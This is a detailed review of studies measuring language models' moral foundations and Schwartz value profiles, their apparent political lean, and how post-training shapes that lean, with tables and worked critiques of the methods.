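Abdulhai and colleagues put each question to a model separately, 50 times, and kept the most common answer. The prompt included an example statement with a rating already attached ("The sky is blue", rated "very relevant"), and the team varied that rating so that it wouldn't favor one answer. Each foundation's score was the average of its items, from 0 to 5. The team compared these scores with published averages for nine human groups: liberals, moderates and conservatives among online volunteers, Americans and Koreans. The distance between a model and a group was the sum of the absolute differences on the five foundations,

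$$D = \sum_{f=1}^{5} |m_f - h_f|$$

where $m_f$ is the model's score on a foundation and $h_f$ is the group's average.

The scores of DaVinci2, the version of GPT-3 that the team studied most closely, were a distance of 1.23 from those of the online conservatives, 1.48 from the moderates' and 4.03 from the liberals'. They were closest to the conservatives' because DaVinci2 scored nearly the same on all five foundations, with care and fairness slightly ahead and authority last. Human conservatives' scores are also nearly equal, so any set of nearly equal scores at roughly the same level will be close to theirs, whatever produced it.

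An invented example shows how far this measure can mislead.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance to liberals | Distance to conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Conservatives | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Model A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose Model A answers 3 to every item, regardless of what it asks. Its scores match the conservatives' perfectly. Model B has exactly the liberals' priorities but rates every item one point higher than they do, so it also counts as closer to the conservatives. Centring the scores would put Model B with the liberals, but Model A would still match the conservatives.

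Another problem is that the online volunteers rated only how relevant various moral concerns were, while the models also answered the agreement items.

The other models were often closest to a Korean group. PaLM was closest to Korean conservatives (a distance of 0.90) and almost as close to Korean moderates (0.93), and DaVinci3 was closest to Korean moderates. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the training text had a slight conservative bias and that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have corrected it in DaVinci3. But DaVinci2 and DaVinci3 were both 4.03 from the online liberals, although DaVinci3 was farther from the online conservatives.

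The team also checked whether the profile was stable by adding 50 random passages of book dialogue before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores varied less overall.

The next prompts were political, such as "You are politically liberal." For each prompt, the table shows the model's distance from the online volunteers and which of the nine groups DaVinci2 was closest to.

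| Prompt | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Nearest group overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 | Online conservatives |
| Liberal | 2.53 | 1.92 | 2.64 | Korean liberals (1.63) |
| Moderate | 3.37 | 1.48 | 1.77 | Korean conservatives (1.03) |
| Conservative | 6.03 | 3.48 | 2.44 | Online conservatives |

The liberal prompt brought the model closer to the online liberals, though it was still closer to the moderates. The conservative prompt made the model less like conservatives than with no prompt, mainly because its answers gave less weight to fairness, which real conservatives value highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

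Finally, they tested whether prompts that change the scores also change behavior. For each foundation, they searched for a one-sentence prompt that raised its score as far as possible above the others. They then put DaVinci2 in a conversation with a fundraiser for Save the Children, 20 times per prompt, and offered it donation amounts from $10 to $250.

| Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Loyalty: "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." | $144.87 ± 6.35 |
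| Purity: "You believe that some people are more important than others." | $112.45 ± 14.91 |
| Fairness: "You believe the rich and poor should be treated with equity." | $108.07 ± 17.15 |
| Authority: "You believe in traditional roles." | $97.71 ± 35.91 |
| "You are politically liberal." | $95.86 ± 7.61 |
| No prompt | $92.66 ± 15.17 |
| Care: "You do not like to cause harm." | $88.09 ± 34.64 |
| "You are politically moderate." | $79.36 ± 10.43 |
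| "You are politically conservative." | $23.93 ± 50.81 |

Donations were 39% lower with the care prompt than with the loyalty prompt, a large difference even with these spreads. The care, authority and no-prompt results are too close and variable to rank. The conservative average is low because the model refused to donate in seven runs out of ten. That low average doesn't fit the theory, since loyalty is a binding foundation and the loyalty prompt produced the largest donations. It also doesn't fit the human evidence that Abdulhai and colleagues cite, in which American conservatives give more than liberals.

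They take the result as a sign that foundation scores correspond to behavior. A simpler explanation is that the sentences affected the donations directly. A model that has just read that it would sacrifice itself for its country may give generously because the sentence is about sacrifice, regardless of its loyalty score.

### Later models and the opposite lean

In 2025, Kirgis used the 116 vignettes to compare 21 models from six companies with a nationally representative American sample. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The models' ratings roughly matched people's on which kinds of violation are worst. They differed most on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially low ratings.

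A general tendency to rate high or low can't explain this pattern, because the models scored above the human average on some foundations and below it on others. Kirgis's scoring formula makes some OpenAI models look too lenient, but that matters less here because it would lower their ratings on every foundation. When explaining their ratings, xAI's models used less language about care and fairness than OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models did, which broadly matches the differences in their scores.

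Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models tended to be further from the human average, rating loyalty and authority violations lower and care, fairness and liberty violations higher. Most of the models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human sample, as were small or early models from every company. In the GPT-3 family, size had the opposite effect. The small Babbage model had a distance of 3.23 from the online conservatives and 6.87 from the liberals, and the much larger DaVinci2 was closer to both.

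These findings are compatible if the smallest GPT-3 models' scores were far from people's mainly because the models answered badly, while recent large models answer competently and differ from people in a consistent direction. It is unclear whether size itself causes the difference, because a company's larger models are often also newer and post-trained differently. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) provides some separate evidence on size. It examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found a left-leaning bias that was greater in larger reward models.

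Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) described the five foundations to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each model to rank them by importance. All seven put care first and fairness second. The paper's title, *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, is Jonathan Haidt's emailed reaction to the early results.

Ranking care and fairness highest is weak evidence of a liberal lean, because politically moderate Americans also score highest on them. More surprisingly, four of the models ranked purity third, although moderates score lowest on it. The description of purity included self-discipline and self-improvement, and GPT-4o's explanation of its ranking used similar terms. A model can endorse self-discipline in the abstract and still rate the disgusting acts in the vignettes leniently.

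Neuman and colleagues then gave the models 12 political scales. On average, the models' answers were more liberal than the typical American's by 13% of a scale's range. The figure was 34% for GPT-4o, and Gemini had no measurable lean. These comparisons use each model's own estimate of the typical American's answers rather than survey data. The estimates were accurate for the one scale where the paper gives a survey figure, and using the midpoints of the scales instead hardly changed the results.

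Not every 2025 study found a lean to the left. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) used agreement statements from the 2009 study of liberals and conservatives. They pooled the answers of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna, an open model with few guardrails. By default, the models agreed with the statements more than either human group did on every foundation. The table shows how much higher the models scored on a six-point scale.

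| Foundation | Above human liberals | Above human conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Authority | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 1.70 | 0.65 |

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues conclude that the models' default answers match neither liberals nor conservatives. By the distance measure from 2023, the models are closer to conservatives (3.49) than to liberals (4.41). Centring the scores makes this difference much larger, with distances of 0.60 from conservatives and 2.59 from liberals, so the models' relative priorities are close to those of conservatives.

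This may be the DaVinci2 problem again. A respondent who agrees strongly with nearly everything has little room at the top of the scale for care and fairness to stand out, which flattens the profile. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues can't tell whether the agreement comes from a general habit or from their prompt. The paper also describes a scale from 1 to 6 but prints a prompt that asks for answers from 0 to 5. If the team never converted the answers, the models' true agreement would be one point higher throughout, but their relative priorities would be the same.

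The models' default answers also resembled the answers they gave when imitating a conservative. When Smith-Vaniz and colleagues asked the models to answer as a conservative, no foundation score changed by more than 0.34 points. When they asked for a liberal, the purity and authority scores each changed by about 1.6 points. The models' scores as liberals were within 0.3 points of real liberals' scores on every foundation, while their scores as conservatives were 0.4 to 0.8 points away from those of real conservatives.

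Personas with life stories did worse. The team wrote 14 liberal and 14 conservative personas, using traits associated with each group in Pew Research Center surveys. One was a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in Iowa. The conservative personas scored about 1.4 points higher than real conservatives on both authority and purity, which suggests a stereotype. However, the human answers date from 2009, and American conservatives may have changed since.

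Differences in the models and questions used could explain why this study and Kirgis's disagree. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models, which Kirgis found to be closer to the human average. They also asked about general principles, and Nunes and colleagues found in 2024 that models' answers to the questionnaire are inconsistent with their answers to the vignettes.

### From foundations to politics

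Even a clear profile of high care and low loyalty doesn't establish that a model is liberal. In Neuman and colleagues' data, Gemini ranked care and fairness first, like the other six models, but had no lean on the political scales.

The political lean is hard to interpret partly because of the choice of human comparison group. Kirgis's American sample wasn't divided by politics, so the label "liberal" rests on differences between liberals and conservatives that earlier researchers had found with the MFQ. But as *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) points out, religious people and people in collectivist cultures also give the binding foundations high weight. A model that scores below the average American on loyalty and purity could therefore resemble American liberals, secular people, or the population of a less religious country. Separating these possibilities would require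 comparing the model with several such groups.

Safety training may also explain the high care scores. Companies train models to avoid helping with harm and to avoid cruel or offensive language, and a model trained this way might well rate a scene of cruelty as extremely wrong whatever its politics. In Kirgis's data, models with high care ratings did not reliably have high fairness ratings, although care and fairness are supposed to go together. Care ratings instead rose and fell with authority and purity ratings. Kirgis attributes this to the work all the companies do to prevent toxic output. If that is right, a high care score partly reflects the caution that companies train into their models.

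Loyalty may be low for a similar reason. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train for directly. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model trained to value honesty may rate this as only slightly wrong. The same training could raise fairness ratings, because one fairness vignette describes a student copying answers in an exam. Honesty training could therefore produce high fairness and low loyalty scores without any political content.

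Nobody has tested this yet. Researchers could do so by separating the loyalty scenes in which being loyal means keeping quiet from the others, such as scenes about abandoning a team. If honesty training is the cause, the models should be unusually lenient only about the first kind.

Training for truthfulness can also affect a model's political lean more directly. When Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on several popular datasets of true and false statements, the models tended to score left-leaning positions higher than right-leaning ones.

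Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing the link between foundations and politics, by altering models' activations to change their moral priorities. They ran 14 open models on care and authority vignettes, recorded the models' activations, and subtracted the average for the authority vignettes from the average for the care vignettes. Adding the resulting vector to a model's activations while it answers a questionnaire should shift its answers toward care and away from authority. If foundations and politics are linked in models as they are in Americans, the model should also describe itself as more liberal.

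The answers to a 21-item form of Schwartz's questionnaire mostly changed as the theory predicts. Universalism and benevolence tended to rise, tradition and conformity tended to fall, and 76% of the predicted changes went in the right direction. On a single question about political position, from very liberal to very conservative, only four of the 14 models became more liberal, while six became more conservative and four hardly changed. The paper's main text nevertheless presents the experiment as recovering the link between binding foundations and conservatism.

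Yu and colleagues suggest that the political result was weak because a single question is noisy and because post-training discourages models from stating a political position. The post-training explanation fits the Qwen2.5 models, whose three base versions became more liberal while their post-trained versions didn't move, but not Llama 3.1, whose two base versions became more conservative. Three of the other models that moved the wrong way had also failed most of the Schwartz predictions, so the intervention may not have worked on them. Still, the experiment gives little support for inferring a model's politics from its care and authority scores.

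### Where the lean arises

A language model could acquire a political lean at any stage of training. It first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, which produces a base model. Post-training then usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimization follows, making preferred responses more likely than rejected ones.

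*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified a sample of 473,837 documents from OLMo 3's public training data and found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The great majority leaned neither way, with 3.84% leaning left and 2.17% leaning right. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which base models often had fairly neutral political positions, while instruction-tuned models were further to the left on both economic and cultural questions.

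Yu and colleagues found that the internal activations of all seven base models they studied separated moral content from breaches of social convention for each of the five foundations. Post-training sharpened this separation for care in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and for purity in Mistral, but weakened it for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen2.5. However, these measurements describe how clearly a model represents a foundation, and a model can represent purity clearly without giving it much weight.

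Neuman and colleagues compared the political leanings of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The post-trained version was 11% more liberal on average over the 12 scales, but the difference varied widely between scales. It was 95% more liberal on a scale of sexism and 43% more liberal on right-wing authoritarianism, yet 33% more conservative on an empathy scale. Without the sexism scale, the average falls to about 3%.

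The base model's answers were also hard to interpret as a political position. It got the most liberal score possible on Pew's ideology index, but it scored near the maximum on right-wing authoritarianism and strongly agreed with every sexism statement. Post-training may have changed how the model responds to questionnaires as much as it changed any political leaning. In the same study, the seven commercial models were asked how much of their lean came from fine-tuning, and their estimates also averaged 11%. That agreement adds little evidence, since a model has no record of its own training.

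In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them at regular intervals to find out when values change. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The questions did not come from the MFQ, and the study did not examine how values arise in the base models.

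Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect, often very early in training. After one Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Most of that change came in the first 9% of training. When the same model was fine-tuned instead on Alpaca, which contains machine-written instructions and responses, its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

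Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, not values. Alpaca's supportive tone may not be political. If its responses are supportive of whatever topic comes up, a model trained on them will tend to support immigration and climate action, and will look left-wing as a result.

Preference optimization with two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although support on climate change rose by 20 and 27 points with two of their three algorithms. They attribute the generally small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually differ in style and length but take similar positions. When they created pairs that took opposite sides, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common algorithm, raised support on immigration by 53 points in a model that already leaned toward support. Another algorithm, which penalizes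 departures from the earlier model, changed almost nothing.

Other evidence suggests that the later stages of training play a bigger role. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested the four public versions of OLMo 3 7B with a measure of bias unrelated to moral foundations. The proportion of biased results was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the final reinforcement learning stage. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attitudes to countries in seven families of open models. The base models were often much more neutral than the post-trained ones, and in six of the seven families post-training moved the answers toward the developer's country or region.

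Post-training doesn't need strongly biased data to produce a strong lean. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, each response $y$ has a reward $r(y)$, and the best possible model after training gives it a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

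where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability in the starting model and $\beta$ is larger when training allows the model to move further from its starting point. Suppose that the starting model is equally likely to give a liberal or a conservative answer, and that the liberal answer has a reward only 0.1 higher, perhaps because slightly more of the human raters preferred it. With $\beta = 10$, the trained model gives the liberal answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 50$, it does so more than 99% of the time.

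Dierking and colleagues also trained models on one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The effect extended to questions about work and family, topics the training had left out. The models also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, which matters for any study that uses persona prompts.

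In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and trained three base models on data mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. On questions that the training covered, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data, even when the team used the probability of every answer instead of counting only the most likely one. On other questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Letting the models reason before answering brought the balance of their answers close to that of the data.

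A political lean can also spread from one model to another. Liu and colleagues trained small models on the outputs of a model with a partisan lean, and the small models acquired the lean even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train models on other models' text, so similar scores from several companies' models may not be independent evidence about human writing in general.

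Liu and colleagues brought every version of Llama they tried back to an even split between the parties with a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data. Balanced data had little effect with DPO, and a model with an extreme lean needed data in which a clear majority of the answers were the other party's.

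## Schwartz value profiles and whether they hold together

Schwartz's questionnaires cover a wider range of values than the MFQ, and his theory predicts how those values relate to one another. Researchers can therefore check whether a model ranks the values as people do, and whether its scores for different values correlate as people's do. A model could pass the first check and fail the second if it answered as 300 different people by giving each the average human scores plus random noise. Its average ranking would match the human one, but a simulated person's score for power would not help predict their score for universalism.

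### Which values models rank highest

In August 2023, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times each (*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, 2024). They centred the scores and compared them with the median of the 49 cultural groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's 2022 study. All four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on achievement, power and face. All except GPT-3.5 also scored above it on self-direction. Security scores were mostly below the median, and the models differed from one another on benevolence and conformity.

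The prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each portrait matched the style they wanted, rather than what the model itself valued. The results are therefore the models' guesses about their developers' intentions, and it is easy to guess that a company wants its chatbot to be tolerant and uninterested in power. The significance tests are not very informative either, because they compare the gap between a model and the human median with the variation among ten runs of the same model. That variation is usually small, so even a minor gap can count as significant.

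Hadar-Shoval and colleagues then gave the models two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power and one between self-direction and tradition. All 80 answers favored universalism or self-direction. These answers agree with the profiles, but the team chose these conflicts because the models differed most from people on the values involved.

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared uncentred PVQ-40 ratings from Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. All three gave high ratings to benevolence and universalism. The odds of a higher rating for these items were about 3.5 times those for openness items. Conservation values, which include tradition, scored about the same as openness.

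ChatGPT gave the highest ratings under all four headings and DeepSeek the lowest under most of them, a kind of difference that centring removes. Segerer's regression partly compensates by estimating each model's overall level separately. With that adjustment, DeepSeek still marked down power and achievement more than the other two models did. The estimated effect cuts the odds of a higher rating to an eighth, but the interval runs from less than a hundredth to nine tenths, and the PVQ-40 has only seven items on these two values.

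Segerer had predicted this result from the collectivism of Chinese culture. DeepSeek's explanations suggest a simpler cause. It wrote that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions, and so gave low ratings to portraits of ambitious people. Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress others, but wrote that its developers and users judge its performance, and answered "a little like me". The two models may differ mainly in how literally they interpret a question about themselves.

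The largest study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 106 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a very different ranking. Stimulation came first for nine of the 12 closed models in its main table, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek's chat model. Universalism came first for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao, and achievement came first for Claude Opus 4.6. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro had benevolence in its top three.

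However, Zhang and colleagues used 242 questions from the World Values Survey instead of Schwartz's questionnaire, and had five language models vote on which of Schwartz's values each question reflects. The models assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's own items treat devotion to friends as benevolence. A model that considers friends very important therefore scores higher on stimulation. The method also gives strange results for people, ranking power second among the average survey respondent's values, whereas people who fill in Schwartz's questionnaire rank power last almost everywhere.

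The paper doesn't describe any centring either, which matters for its main finding that leading models form a tight cluster outside the range of human profiles. The closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with an average distance of 0.53 among people. Some of that gap may come from models giving higher ratings overall rather than having different priorities. The study is good evidence that models resemble one another more than people do, but weak evidence that they value excitement most.

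### The human ranking and the exception

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, examined both the ranking and the structure of the models' values. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Each model answered 300 times with each of five prompts, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

The plain prompt asked how much each described person was "like you". The other four told the model whom to answer as:

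- a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia, with 60 names from each of five ethnic groups
- a random combination of age, gender, occupation and hobby
- a character that the model had described in two or three sentences
- a person who holds one particular value, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor

The anchors came from a different values questionnaire, so they did not repeat the PVQ's items. For example, the anchor for one kind of conformity was "obeying all rules and laws".

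To compare rankings, the team centred the scores, averaged them over the 300 runs and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the human order. If $d_i$ is the difference between a value's rank in the model and in people, and there are $n$ values, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The agreement score is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Many combinations of model and prompt scored above 0.8, and the value anchors scored between 0.75 and 0.85.

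GPT-4 with the plain prompt was the exception, with a correlation near zero. It ranked obedience to rules first and caring for those close to oneself 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first. With 19 values, these differences of 15 and 17 places alone lower the correlation by 0.45. GPT-4 probably answered this way because it was describing itself as a chatbot, which follows rules but has no family or close friends to care for. When it answered under a surname, caring for those close to oneself rose to a tie near the top.

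In this study, the surname prompt comes closest to producing a default profile that avoids this problem. The table shows centred scores for some of the 19 values at temperature 0.

| Value | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (care) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| Self-direction (thought) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.48 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
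| Universalism (tolerance) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Universalism (nature) | −0.10 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.55 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.35 | 0.23 | −0.34 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.62 | −0.88 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| Power (dominance) | −1.40 | −2.82 | −2.98 | −2.39 | −2.70 |

All four models score well above people on tolerance and far below them on power. They also score low on tradition, but hardly lower than people do, so a low tradition score alone does not make a model unusual. Rank correlations do not show the gap on power, because a value ranked last stays last however low its score is.

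GPT-4 gave the same average score to six values, including all those that people rank highest, probably because it chose the highest rating for nearly every admirable portrait. Its profile shows little beyond a low score for power. Gemini's profile was unstable. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, its score for care fell from 1.56 to −0.10 and its rank from third to 13th, while the other models' scores for care changed by at most 0.2.

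Other methods give more support to power's low rank than to any one top value. *STONIC* (2026) infers models' values from their responses to scenarios. Power came last on three of its four measures, but the top value was benevolence, conformity or security, depending on the set of scenarios.

### Comparing the models' values with the human circle

For the second check, Rozen and colleagues examined which values varied together, rather than their averages. They used multidimensional scaling to plot the 19 values in two dimensions according to their correlations across the 300 runs for one model and prompt. Researchers use the same technique to test whether people's values form Schwartz's circle.

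A map made this way has no natural orientation, so the team shifted and rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, a step known as Procrustes analysis. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so a perfect match scores 0.

The paper gives no score for a random map, but it is possible to work one out. The standard version of the measure first scales both maps to the same size, which keeps the misfit between 0 and 1. If $n$ values are evenly spaced on a ring and their labels are in random order, the expected misfit is about

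$$1 - \frac{3}{2(n-1)}$$

which is 0.92 for 19 values. The published scores are all between 0 and 1, so they are probably on this scale. In the table, the first number in each cell is for a temperature of 0 and the second for 0.7.

| Model | Plain | Surname | Demographic | Written character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
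| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

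The misfit ranged from 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain prompt and from 0.10 to 0.23 with a value anchor. The misfits for the other prompts were mostly in between. With the plain prompt, GPT-4's map was no closer to the human circle than a random arrangement.

The anchored result does not depend on giving the model all 57 items at once. When Rozen and colleagues presented the items one after another to the two Llama models, the misfit with value anchors was 0.14 for the larger model and 0.18 for the smaller.

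### Why one anchored value produces a circle

An anchor mentions only one value, so the model gets no instruction on how to rate the other 18. Rozen and colleagues lined up the results from all the anchors and plotted the average score against distance around the circle from the anchored value. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors nearly as high, and values on the far side lowest. In five of the six models, the scores followed a sine wave.

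A simplified example with six values, evenly spaced around the circle, shows how this pattern produces correlations. In it, a model rates the anchored value 6, its two neighbors 5, the next two 3 and the opposite value 2.

| Anchor | Benevolence | Tradition | Security | Achievement | Stimulation | Self-direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tradition | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
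| Security | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Achievement | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Each row is one simulated person. Benevolence and tradition tend to be high in the same rows, and their correlation is 0.5. Benevolence and security have a correlation of −0.5. Benevolence and achievement are opposites, so one always falls when the other rises, and their correlation is −1. Multidimensional scaling arranges the six values in a ring, with benevolence close to tradition and on the opposite side from achievement.

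The general case also explains why a model's ranking and its structure can come apart. Suppose that value $i$ is at angle $\theta_i$ on the circle and the anchor is at angle $\varphi$. The score is then

$$x_i = b_i + a\cos(\theta_i - \varphi)$$

where $b_i$ is the general popularity of the value and $a$ is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are evenly spread around the circle, the cosine terms cancel out in the average, leaving $b_i$. The ranking therefore depends only on general popularity. The correlation between two values does not involve $b_i$ at all and equals $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$. For 19 evenly spaced values, it is 0.95 between neighbors.

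Scores that fall steadily on both sides of the anchor produce a ring even if they don't form an exact wave. This may be why Gemma 2 9B, the one model without a clear wave, still had a misfit of only 0.10.

The arithmetic shows that much of the result comes from the design. The anchors already vary in every direction around the circle, so the model only has to know which values go together. That knowledge is still an achievement, because the model is never told that a person devoted to rules is unlikely to seek excitement.

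Newer models can do this too. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted seven open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, with descriptions of Schwartz's ten values. They calculated similarity to the human map as 1 minus the misfit, multiplied by 100. The scores ranged from 71 to 88, while a random arrangement of ten values would average about 17. Larger models did not consistently score higher.

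Yehudai and colleagues also tried to match the mix of people in a real population, where up to 53% have no single dominant value. Using the unprompted model's answers for this group raised the average similarity from 79.4 to 82.8. They conclude that an unprompted model is a good stand-in for such people, but the evidence is weak, because adding many nearly identical answers changes the correlations little if those answers are close to the average of the others, whatever kind of respondent they represent.

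### Knowledge of human values or a profile of its own

Rozen and colleagues interpret the anchored results as showing a "deeper, implicit understanding of human value structures". They also conclude from the plain-prompt results that models are not individuals with coherent priorities. These conclusions are compatible because knowing how values fit together is different from having a set of them. A psychologist who filled in 300 questionnaires, each in the role of someone with a different leading value, would also produce the circle, regardless of their own values.

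The strongest evidence for learned structure comes from prompts that mention no values. Gemma 2 9B had a misfit of 0.12 when prompted with only titles and surnames, almost as low as with value anchors. It must have connected names with values and kept each imagined person's values consistent with one another. Gemini did this much less well, with a misfit of 0.57 to 0.71 on the same prompts.

Measurements of models' internal activations support the same conclusion. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the activation directions for values a model expresses unprompted with those for values it expresses on instruction. The component they shared arranged the ten values in roughly Schwartz's circular order, while the differences between them did not. This suggests that the circle is part of how the model represents values in general, rather than something it constructs only when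 told to play a role.

*Steering Geometry* (2026) reports a weaker match. For each value, it derived a direction in the model's activations that pushes the output toward that value, then compared the distances between these directions with those the theory predicts. The best method gave a correlation of 0.50 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the match improved with model size in two Qwen families. Some methods changed the model's behavior but produced directions that barely resembled Schwartz's circle, so a model can evidently express a value without using the part of its activations that reflects the theory.

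Similar wording could also explain part of the learned structure. Items about neighboring values use similar language, so a system that recognizes similar sentences could reproduce part of the circle without any information about people. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) did this with the PVQ-RR, using numerical representations of the items' text and no respondents. Similar wording is a better explanation for why neighboring values go together than for why opposing values conflict. A sentence about wealth and a sentence about protecting nature differ in topic but don't contradict each other, and the paper had to adapt its method to reproduce negative correlations. Language models could also learn the conflict from their training text, which contains many descriptions of people who have to choose between such goals.

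The high misfit with the plain prompt is weaker evidence than it seems that models have no profile of their own. The human circle comes from differences between people, but all 300 runs in the plain condition come from a single respondent. One person who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would also produce mostly small, random changes, which would not be expected to form a circle. At a temperature of 0, some of Gemma 2 27B's scores never changed, so there were no correlations to calculate.

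With the plain prompt, models gave inconsistent answers to items that measure the same value, which a respondent with clear priorities should not do. GPT-4's ranking of values changed completely when the prompt gave it a surname. In experiments by Kovač and colleagues, GPT-3.5's ranking in a chat message was almost unrelated to its ranking in a piece of code. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues argue that flexibility does not rule out an underlying profile, since a person can guess how someone from another culture would answer and still have values of their own. That is true, but a person's own answers don't usually change this much with the format of the questionnaire.

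A fairer comparison with people would treat each model as one respondent and look at the differences between models. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues came close when they pooled their 40 questionnaires, but ten runs of each of four models amount to little more than four respondents. Some neighboring values were strongly correlated, such as hedonism and stimulation (0.78) and conformity and tradition (0.62). Others that should go together were negatively correlated, including stimulation and self-direction (−0.47), conformity and security (−0.46) and benevolence and conformity (−0.55). The researchers count the last of these as support for Schwartz's model, although the two values are next to each other on his circle.

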